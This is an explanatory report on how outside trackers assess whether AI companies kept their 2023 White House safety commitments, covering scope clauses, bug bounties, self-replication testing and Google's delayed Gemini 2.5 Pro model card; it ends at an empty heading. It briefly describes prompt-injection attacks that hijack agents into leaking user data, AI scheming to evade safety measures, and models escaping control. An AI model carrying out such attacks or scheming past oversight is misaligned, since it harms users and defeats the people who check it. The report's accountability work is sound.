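# Independent trackers of AI companies' White House commitments

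## What did the companies promise, and who was supposed to check?

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The administration appointed nobody to check whether they kept their promises. A few people and groups outside government, called trackers in this report, publicly record whether the companies do what they promised. They include a researcher with a website, some journalists and a campaign group. Trackers cannot demand documents, so most of their evidence is what companies choose to publish or say when asked.

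Seven companies signed the commitments on July 21, 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists them as the technology giants Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple came last, on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Elon Musk's xAI never appeared on the public list. FedScoop reported in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that it could not establish whether the White House had ever asked the company to sign.

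### The eight promises

The first seven companies signed up to a short document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, they undertook to:

1. Test their models by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do harmful or unintended things. The promise is for "internal and external red-teaming", with independent experts taking part. The areas to test include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication and bias.
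2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments, through a forum that develops common safety standards.
3. Protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are enough to run or copy it. Companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.
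4. Reward outsiders who find flaws, through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes". A company could also simply add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a standing offer of a reward to people who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, using watermarks or data about where a file came from. Ee and O'Brien noticed that text is missing from this promise.
6. Tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually call such a report a model card or system card.
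7. Prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Trackers' findings depend mostly on the commitments about red-teaming, model weights, bug bounties and public reports. Bounties and reports are the easiest to check, because a bounty programme has public rules and anyone can see whether a report is online. The commitment to secure model weights is fairly specific, but the work happens inside the company, and outsiders mostly see what the company discloses. It is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" a field of research.

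Even the red-teaming promise doesn't explicitly specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out. A company could discover that its model helps with weapons design, publish the finding in its model card and release the model the same day, and it would still have kept both promises as written.

### Which models count

Most of the concrete duties apply only to some models, which are defined in a scope clause. The companies that signed in July 2023 agreed to a different scope clause from those that signed in September.

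In the White House text of July, promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for images. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". In both versions the limit applies to the promises that trackers can most usefully check, which cover red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports.

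Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, and the best model anyone has released scores 100. A company whose own best model scores 60 now releases one that scores 75. The September wording covers the new model and requires a public report on it because it beats the company's previous best, while the July wording exempts it because it scores below 100. A second-round signatory such as Cohere therefore took on duties for models that a first-round signatory in the same position could release without any.

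The reverse can also happen on a literal reading. If a company has an unreleased model at 120 and releases a smaller one at 110, the July wording covers the release because the comparison is with "currently released models". The September wording does not, because the company has already "produced" a stronger model. The drafters probably did not intend this.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean current in July 2023, in which case the bar stays at GPT-4 and most flagship models of later years clear it. Or it could mean current on the day of release, in which case only a model that beats everything on the market counts. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took the clause to cover "the next generation" of models, which does not settle the question. Neither reading comes with a test for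 "overall more powerful", and a model might lead at coding but trail at everything else. Anyone accusing a July signatory of breaking its word over a particular model must first judge whether the clause covers that model, and the company can always contest that judgement.

The September White House text is broader in scope for companies behind the frontier, but weaker elsewhere. Companies need to address the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. This is somewhat reasonable because several second-round companies mainly build products on other firms' models, but it also makes it easier for them to justify not doing something.

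### No deadline, no penalty

Both versions say the companies intend the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither gives an end date. A change of president does not meet the condition, and nobody has the job of deciding when it has been met.

Neither version requires a company to report its progress to the government. The closest commitment is to publish reports on new models, but it has no deadline, so a company can release a model and say months later that the report is still coming. There is also no deadline for setting up a bounty programme, and no penalty for breaking any of the eight promises. An Associated Press story published by PBS on the day of the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some of the promises call for third-party oversight without any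 detail on who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The White House described the July promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, oversight and enforcement.

The promises do have some legal weight, however. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has a general power under Section 5 of its founding act to pursue unfair and deceptive practices. The agency had previously found that a company's failure to keep certain public promises may be such a practice. But someone would first have to notice the breach, and the agency would have to be willing to bring a case.

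### Did the companies still consider themselves bound?

Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether their commitments still stood. Three gave a clear yes: Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it "intends to follow through", and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that avoided the question. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI, and IBM argued against mandatory third-party audits. The article includes no reply from the other seven, among them Google, Meta and Apple.

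A company's silence is weak evidence that it has backed away from its commitments. Google had published an update on its progress in 2023, and Salesforce had done the same in the autumn of 2024. Still, thirteen of the sixteen companies had an easy chance to confirm that their public promises still stood and did not take it.

A second inquiry, by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, produced more detail. In December 2024 the Center asked signatories what they had done to meet each promise, and the companies' accounts of their own work, published in Brennan Center (2025), were uneven. Google went through all eight promises and listed many projects. Inflection also went through all eight, and conceded that it had no formal watermarking system and was still exploring ways to bring in independent experts to evaluate its models. Palantir replied that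 it does not focus on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most of the promises address, and described its general practices instead. Amazon sent a broad statement. Microsoft's written reply dealt only with a separate accord on deceptive AI content in elections, though the Center had asked about both. Before writing to the companies, the Center had searched for earlier accounts of progress from Inflection and Palantir and found none, more than a year after each had signed.

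Anthropic's position has since become less clear. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the company had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour them. In July 2026 Anthropic updated a web page that matches its practices to its voluntary pledges. The notes under each practice cite a G7 code of conduct, the pledges from the Seoul summit and several others, but not the 2023 White House commitments. The page also separates Anthropic's voluntary safety policy from the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The 2023 wording also leaves open whether a state law of that kind could count as the "regulations"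 that end the White House commitments.

### Who stepped in

In the academic paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a rubric to score companies on their promises. MIT Technology Review looked at the companies' progress after a year. The trackers' own work comes in four kinds, and it matters which kind a finding comes from.

The most basic kind of tracker is a catalogue of what each company has said it will do. Zach Stein-Perlman kept one on the website AI Lab Watch. A catalogue makes it much easier to notice when a company drops or rewrites a pledge, though it contains no judgement of the companies.

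A scorecard of safety practice scores or grades each company on criteria that the tracker chooses, whether or not the company promised to meet them. Stein-Perlman also ran one, and announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, still runs a prominent scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of those three is among the sixteen White House signatories, so their grades cannot reflect broken White House commitments. Anthropic's first place likewise does not show that it kept all eight commitments.

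The White House commitments contain no dates, so trackers cannot grade companies against a deadline. The Seoul commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, do include one. Companies made them to the UK and South Korean governments in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers a company tests for, the level of risk it considers too high and what it will do at that level. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, records that the frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker graded the companies once that deadline arrived.

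A case report examines whether a company kept its promises for a single model release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In a Fortune story, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) checked the July 2023 text and concluded that the model was "almost certainly" in scope. Because a case report can name a company, a model and a promise, it is the most pointed of the four, but also the most open to dispute over what "more powerful than the current industry frontier" means.

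## How did AI Lab Watch record promises and score companies?

Zach Stein-Perlman kept AI Lab Watch's list of promises separate from its scorecard. He scored companies on what he thought they should do, so a company could keep every promise on the list and still score close to zero.

Stein-Perlman launched the site on April 30, 2024, and announced the commitments page on May 31. At the launch he described AI Lab Watch as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person, and asked readers for criticism, collaborators and an institution to host the project. He had originally aimed partly to attract public attention, but weeks before the launch he realised that he was not on track to get it. He told one reader that a site capable of attracting that attention would need criteria that more people agreed with, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring. He expected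 somebody else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute's index, for which AI experts rate the companies, fits much of that description.

### The list of promises

Stein-Perlman collected promises relevant to AI safety and extreme risks, along with any others that seemed notable. The White House promises to test models for weapons knowledge and to protect model weights fit these criteria much better than the promise to help with climate change.

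He thought the list was the best of the site's resource pages, and he wrote in his announcement on AI Lab Watch that these pages were "not connected to the scorecard". But the first scorecard also gave some credit for promises. One of its criteria was a commitment to assess a model's risks before deployment.

In the same announcement he argued that a company with a good safety practice should publicise it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is following it. Doing so earns the company credit, makes it more likely to follow through and makes it easier for others to do the same. Even when there is disagreement about the risks, a company can promise to act if a specified warning sign appears. If a precaution is burdensome for one company and useless unless the others join in, a company can promise to take it once it is assured that every other frontier developer will too. The White House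 commitments include neither kind of conditional promise.

Stein-Perlman also listed good promises that no company had made by May 2024. No company had promised to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, or never to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company. No company had promised "anything concrete" about external auditors either. Fifteen companies had by then promised the White House that they would do external red-teaming, so he evidently thought that promise too vague to count.

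### From criteria to a score

Stein-Perlman built the scorecard from actions he thought would make AI safer. He turned each action into a criterion, scored every company on it using public information, and grouped the criteria into categories. Each criterion and category had a weight that reflected how much it currently mattered for safety and how much the criteria could reveal about it. An important practice could therefore get less weight if outsiders could barely observe it.

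In May 2025 he replaced the first scorecard with one that he had redone from scratch. Lightcone, the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong, designed the new site, where readers could click on a score to see the details behind it. In an update of July 13, two months before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, AI Lab Watch (2025) listed these scores, all in per cent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
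|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
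| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. Scheming is when an AI fakes good behaviour and works around safety measures to gain power. The security category covers preparations to protect model weights and code from the most capable hacking organisations. Planning means preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

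A company's total is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by its weight. For Anthropic:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.47

This rounds to 27%, more than three-quarters of which comes from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, but it fell further behind in other categories, so its total was lower. xAI and Microsoft both scored 3%, but xAI earned most of its score by sharing information about risks, while Microsoft earned most of its score through safety research.

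Only some of the White House promises have a counterpart in these categories. The promise on red-teaming resembles the risk assessment category, and information sharing has a category, but bug bounties and watermarks do not. Stein-Perlman set a much higher bar for protecting model weights than the White House did, so a company could keep its White House promise on weights in full and still get 0% for its preparations against the world's best hackers.

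### Hendrycks's objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, criticised the first version of AI Lab Watch in the discussion of its launch. His broadest complaint was that the site advertised a focus on extreme risks but mostly measured preparation for rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. He thought the risk assessment criteria gave too little priority to biological threats. In the training category, a company earned twice as many points for having somebody work on scalable oversight as it did for red-teaming. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Hendrycks objected that outsiders can actually assess red-teaming, and that two other categories already rewarded much the same work as scalable oversight.

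The 2025 version partly addressed this. Risk assessment became the category with the most weight, and the home page opened with Stein-Perlman's worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But scheming still had a weight of 21%, compared with 12% for misuse.

Hendrycks also thought the security scores looked reversed, since the big technology companies have far more experience protecting valuable systems than startups such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Stein-Perlman had the same impression of Google. He replied in AI Lab Watch's other launch thread that it was hard to measure the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and asked for suggestions. A low security score therefore meant that a company had published little evidence of good security, and may have shown nothing about how hard its models would be to steal.

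The criticism most relevant to the White House commitments concerned Microsoft's score of 1% for risk assessment. Hendrycks found this surprising because the companies had all signed the commitments and so were "all checking for these hazards". But a tracker is supposed to find out whether companies did what they promised. Microsoft's signature shows that it promised to run tests, and outsiders need published results to judge whether it ran them well. In the same comment, Hendrycks complained that the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary promises, which he considered easy to break. That view is hard to reconcile with treating a signature as evidence of testing. Microsoft's score for risk assessment was still 1% in July 2025.

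He had more success arguing that the scorecard penalised companies for releasing model weights openly. Another reader disagreed at first, then decided that this was a bug. A company could meet the first deployment criterion with a good risk assessment, but later criteria required safeguards such as checking customers' identities, which nobody can consistently enforce once the weights are public. Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed, but doubted that fixing them would change any company's score.

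Hendrycks also wanted points for how companies behave towards legislation. Stein-Perlman later built a separate page about this and drew on it for a blog post, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). The post records, for instance, that Google opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, unless legislators amended it, and that Anthropic supported the later SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it. The July 2025 scorecard has no category for policy advocacy.

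### Do the percentages mislead?

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who had done some of the design, defended the scores because readers could start with the unusually high or low ones instead of facing a mass of prose. Anders Lindström, another reader, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered him.

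Lindström had a point about the scale. Full marks would presumably mean that a company did everything on Stein-Perlman's list, but Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". So Anthropic's 27% does not mean that it is 27% of the way to being safe. One reader of the first version had warned that a company could get the top score and still cause a catastrophe.

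Changing the weights affects the percentages more than the ranking. In 2024 a reader asked for a way to try out different weights, and Stein-Perlman posted the scores as a spreadsheet. If all seven categories in the 2025 table count equally, Anthropic gets about 26%, DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, Meta and xAI 4% each, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. The order stays the same except that xAI catches up with Meta. The category scores are still one person's judgement, but a different company would come first only if those scores changed or most of the weight went to scheming, security and planning.

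### Is it worth tracking promises at all?

Stein-Perlman also doubted the value of checking whether companies keep their word. He discussed this online with Adam Zerner, a forum user who had proposed a watchdog with a "wall of shame" for companies that backed away from safety commitments. Stein-Perlman said that he was tracking such things but was not trying to publicise them loudly enough to make companies comply. He said he was interested in advising, or perhaps hiring, someone who would.

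One of his doubts about a wall of shame was that it discourages companies from making definite promises. He argued that a company that makes several real promises and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any. His scores give this some support. xAI and DeepSeek did not sign the White House commitments, so they could not appear on a wall of shame for breaking them, but they scored only 3% and 1%. The three highest scorers could appear on it, because each either signed the commitments or belongs to a company that did.

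If nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments, those that intend to keep them get the same praise for signing as those that don't, but have to do more work. Stein-Perlman argued that companies should announce their good practices, which works best if somebody notices when they stop following them. He had complained in May 2024, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, that people paid almost no attention to whether companies were following their safety policies.

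Zerner suggested a table that would remove the advantage of staying silent, with a column for each company and a row for each desirable action. A cell would be black if the company had not promised the action, orange if it had promised it and green if it was doing it. A company with a broken promise would rank above a company with no promise. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but replied that nearly all commitments are too weak or vague, that they follow no common standard and that statements about the future are easy to make. He concluded that it was better to focus on something other than commitments.

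Under Zerner's scheme, every signatory of the White House commitments would have turned orange in all eight rows on the day it signed, before doing any work. Orange would also cover both promises a company has broken and promises it has not yet kept, which are often impossible to tell apart without deadlines. The complaint about standards is weaker for these commitments, however, because companies that signed in the same round share a text, which makes them easier to compare than companies that each wrote their own safety policy.

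Stein-Perlman worried less that companies would clearly violate their policies than that the policies were so weak, vague or opaque that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe. He therefore thought tracking compliance was overrated compared with tracking how well a company is preparing for future dangers. The same objection applies to the White House promise on red-teaming, because it does not tie release decisions to test results.

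He is probably right that a scorecard measures safety better than a list of promises does, but the list could help the Federal Trade Commission bring a deception case. The commission would need to point to something the company had told the public, so a low score for not doing something the company never promised wouldn't help.

### After September 2025

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, and the post on policy advocacy was its last. He has since written about political donations and tax. On his LessWrong profile, he lists the site as a previous project and describes his current work as research on priorities for philanthropy. He names no successor there or on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, and nobody appears to have taken the site over. The Future of Life Institute's index is a separate project with its own graders. Stein-Perlman has recommended the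 Midas Project, among other organisations, to donors, partly because it takes no money from the industry.

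## Which companies were found to fall short of the White House commitments?

Trackers have published specific complaints about OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, four of the sixteen signatories. The complaints concern bug bounties that exclude the models, tests for self-replication that two companies do not appear to run, and safety reports that were late, contained little or were never published. Some smaller signatories, such as Inflection, described gaps of their own when asked. In most of these cases, the company had taken some steps to meet the commitment, and the dispute is about whether they were enough.

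In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Stein-Perlman provided the first findings of this kind for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Overall, he thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly.

### Bug bounties that leave out the models

The companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. A programme like that pays somebody who finds a security hole in the website, but not somebody who gets the model to explain how to make a weapon. According to Stein-Perlman, programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the promise but left out important safety problems, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and getting a model to help with misuse.

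Transformer counted OpenAI's exclusion as a failure to meet the commitment, but Stein-Perlman told the publication that the language was so vague that a bounty excluding many issues with models "arguably complies". The White House text gives some support to both views. It lists unsafe behaviour as an example of what bounties should uncover, but it also lets a company add its AI systems to an existing programme. OpenAI's exclusion went against the purpose of the commitment, but it is much harder to show that it broke the wording.

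OpenAI has since closed part of the gap by launching a second public bounty, for safety problems, on March 25, 2026, two years and eight months after signing. The programme (OpenAI, 2026) covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions.

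Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI says it periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join them. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. So a researcher who hijacks a shopping agent can now claim a reward through the public program, but one who gets ChatGPT to help with a pathogen would normally need a place in a private campaign.

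### Tests for self-replication

The red-teaming promise includes testing for self-replication. Stein-Perlman found that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to do this. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company doesn't specifically test for self-replication, but does assess whether its models can carry out cyber operations autonomously, which could be considered a precursor.

The finding about Meta is the firmest of the four because the company confirmed it. Meta's substitute is reasonable up to a point. A model that is very bad at operating and attacking computers will probably struggle to copy itself onto new ones. But a model that does well on the cyber tests might be able to replicate, and only a direct test would show whether it can. A model might also copy itself without hacking anything, using access that somebody had already given it. Meta could have argued that none of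 its models was powerful enough to fall under the scope clause, but the spokesperson's reported answer did not rely on that argument.

The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. Stein-Perlman had found no sign of the tests, but a company can run tests without telling anyone. In the same article, Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, said that even when companies claim to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. The reporting promise should help because it covers the results of adversarial testing, but it applies only to models within scope.

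Insiders sometimes provide the missing information. Transformer cited a Washington Post story in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The commitments set no minimum length for testing, so OpenAI could have done this without breaking them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

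The best-documented complaint is that Google broke its promise to publish reports on significant new public releases. On March 25, 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a safety report.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that the model had undergone testing before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But TIME noted that Google had opened the model days earlier to all free Gemini users, a group of hundreds of millions of people. Doshi's explanation also fits poorly with the White House commitment, which covers "public releases" and has no exception for experiments.

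Nolan and Kahn published their story about the missing report on April 9, and the model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. The card was short, at six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

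Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the card was "meager". It lacked key results, such as details of attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or had finished and was holding back the results until the full launch. Unfinished testing would contradict Doshi and put the red-teaming promise in doubt, while withheld results would be a problem only for the reporting promise.

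On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, TIME reported. A longer report followed in late June. Google had said that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", which may later fall short of the White House commitment, since that covers every significant new model in scope. Bankston worried that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity would not be evaluated separately, although adapting a model can change its behaviour markedly.

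### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, judged Google against the Seoul commitments instead. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses the company of two violations. PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment and consider external evaluations, because its first report came almost a month late and mentioned no external testing. PauseAI also argues that Google explicitly broke a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. Reporters had asked Google whether government institutes had tested the model, and it hadn't answered.

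On August 29, 2025, 60 British lawmakers made a similar accusation in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, asks the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

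The letter is a little unfair to Google when it says that only a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after release, because it leaves out the 17 pages Google added on April 28. It correctly says that Google had still not named its external testers.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the institute access only after the release on March 25. Google disclosed who had been involved about five months after the launch, and under pressure. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, though there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

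None of this establishes a breach of the White House commitments. The letter does not mention them, though Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that critics had cited them in the spring. In the commitments, companies promised red-teaming with independent experts, who need not work for a government. If Apollo Research or one of the other firms tested the model before its release, Google may have kept that promise despite the institute's late access. Google's reported answer doesn't give dates for those firms' testing.

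### Can a report be late without a deadline?

In a forum discussion of the letter, one participant objected that Google had not necessarily broken any promise about reporting. The Seoul commitments require companies to "publicly report" what their models can do, and the White House commitments include a promise to publish reports, but neither requires publication by the day of release. The participant also thought that Google was, at worst, the third-best company at publishing evaluation results. They argued that a release-day deadline could lead companies to rush their tests, and that a deadline one month after release would be better.

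Another participant replied that people naturally take a promise to inform the public about a model as a promise to do so in time, because informing them late would be of little use. The participant added that if Google had wanted two months, it could have said so when it signed.

A defender of the letter gave a different answer, citing PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document with the same analysis as the campaign's web page. This person explained that the main complaint was about testing, not lateness as such. In their view, the delay suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had arranged no external testing, although it had promised to assess risks before deployment. The claim about external testing goes further than the evidence, because Google has admitted to late access only for the government institute.

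The objector then apologised for not having read everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps those commitments did not matter much. The objector did not concede the same about the White House commitments, and the objection is still strong there. Google published a report, and nothing in the text of those commitments rules out a 22-day delay. The stronger complaint under the White House wording is that the April 16 card left out much of what the promise lists. Google had added a good part of the missing information by April 28, so the remaining complaint is that the public had the model for nearly five weeks without the information that was supposed to come with it.

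### Other late, thin or missing reports

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI told TIME it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch. It might dispute that Deep Research was a "significant model public release", since the tool is a research assistant built on a model, but it published a report anyway.

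In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish any safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan reported that the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Under the White House commitments, that defence works only if the scope clause compares a model with the best on the market, rather than with the models of July 2023, which GPT-4.1 easily beats. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety report. Without a new report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the risks had grown too.

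Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it for being short and lacking detail. Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bankston told Fortune that the major developers' failures were particularly disappointing because they had volunteered to produce these reports, first for the Biden administration and then under a G7 code of conduct.

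### What happens when somebody asks the companies

In the autumn of 2024, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, asked companies directly what they had done. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that six of the first seven signatories supplied details, while Inflection sent only a general statement. All seven said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release.

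The companies' answers included some evidence in their favor. Google pointed to a contest in which researchers look for blind spots that let image generators produce harmful pictures. The White House commitments allow contests instead of bounties, so this partly answers the complaint that Google's bounty did not cover how its models behave. Anthropic and OpenAI said that government safety institutes in the UK and US had tested their newest models before launch. But Miller noticed that no company used the word "audit" when describing its progress.

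In September 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card with each major new system. But OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that May and didn't publish its system card until August, a longer delay than the one for which Google was later criticized.

EPIC was more critical and filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission. According to Miller, the complaint concerned data scraping, inadequate testing for inaccuracy and bias, and reporting commitments under Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its outcome therefore would not clearly show whether the agency would enforce the July 2023 commitments.

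The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates companies only on the AI Elections Accord, a pledge on deceptive election content that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. The Center had told signatories by email that the report would analyse their progress on both the accord and the White House commitments. That analysis might have produced the first ratings on the White House commitments based on the companies' own replies. The two pledges are easy to confuse because each contains eight commitments.

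The ratings would have been weak evidence in any case, because they mostly measured how much detail a company gave. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers assumed good faith and did not check the companies' claims against outside information. Google got "partially met" for public education based on a brief progress update, and "met" for the same promise based on a fuller letter to a senator.

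The unrated replies on the White House commitments are still useful, especially for comparing answers to the same promise. Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon about bounties, said the company encourages researchers to report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI technologies, but gave no details of rewards. The Center published the other replies in the same file. OpenAI cited payments of $200 to $20,000 but did not mention that its programme excluded problems with models. Palantir cited a bounty it had started in 2019, four years before it signed the commitments. Stability described how it manages vulnerabilities but mentioned no bounty, contest or prize.

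Some replies cited other promises as evidence. Google, for example, listed its signing of the Seoul commitments to show that it was keeping its White House promise to share information. Stability said it had set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after promising to red-team. The published replies include none from Meta or Anthropic.

Inflection replied that its bounty had initially focused on ordinary platform flaws, though AI features were now in scope. A year and a half after signing the commitments, it wrote that it "plan[s] to provide" public reports, although the scope clause may well have excused a company so far behind the frontier from providing them. In November 2024 Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, had told MLex that the company was continuing its work on "internal and external red-teaming". That is hard to reconcile with its admission to the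 Center two months later that it was still looking for ways to involve independent experts.

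## How does tracking of the Seoul commitments differ, and what has it found?

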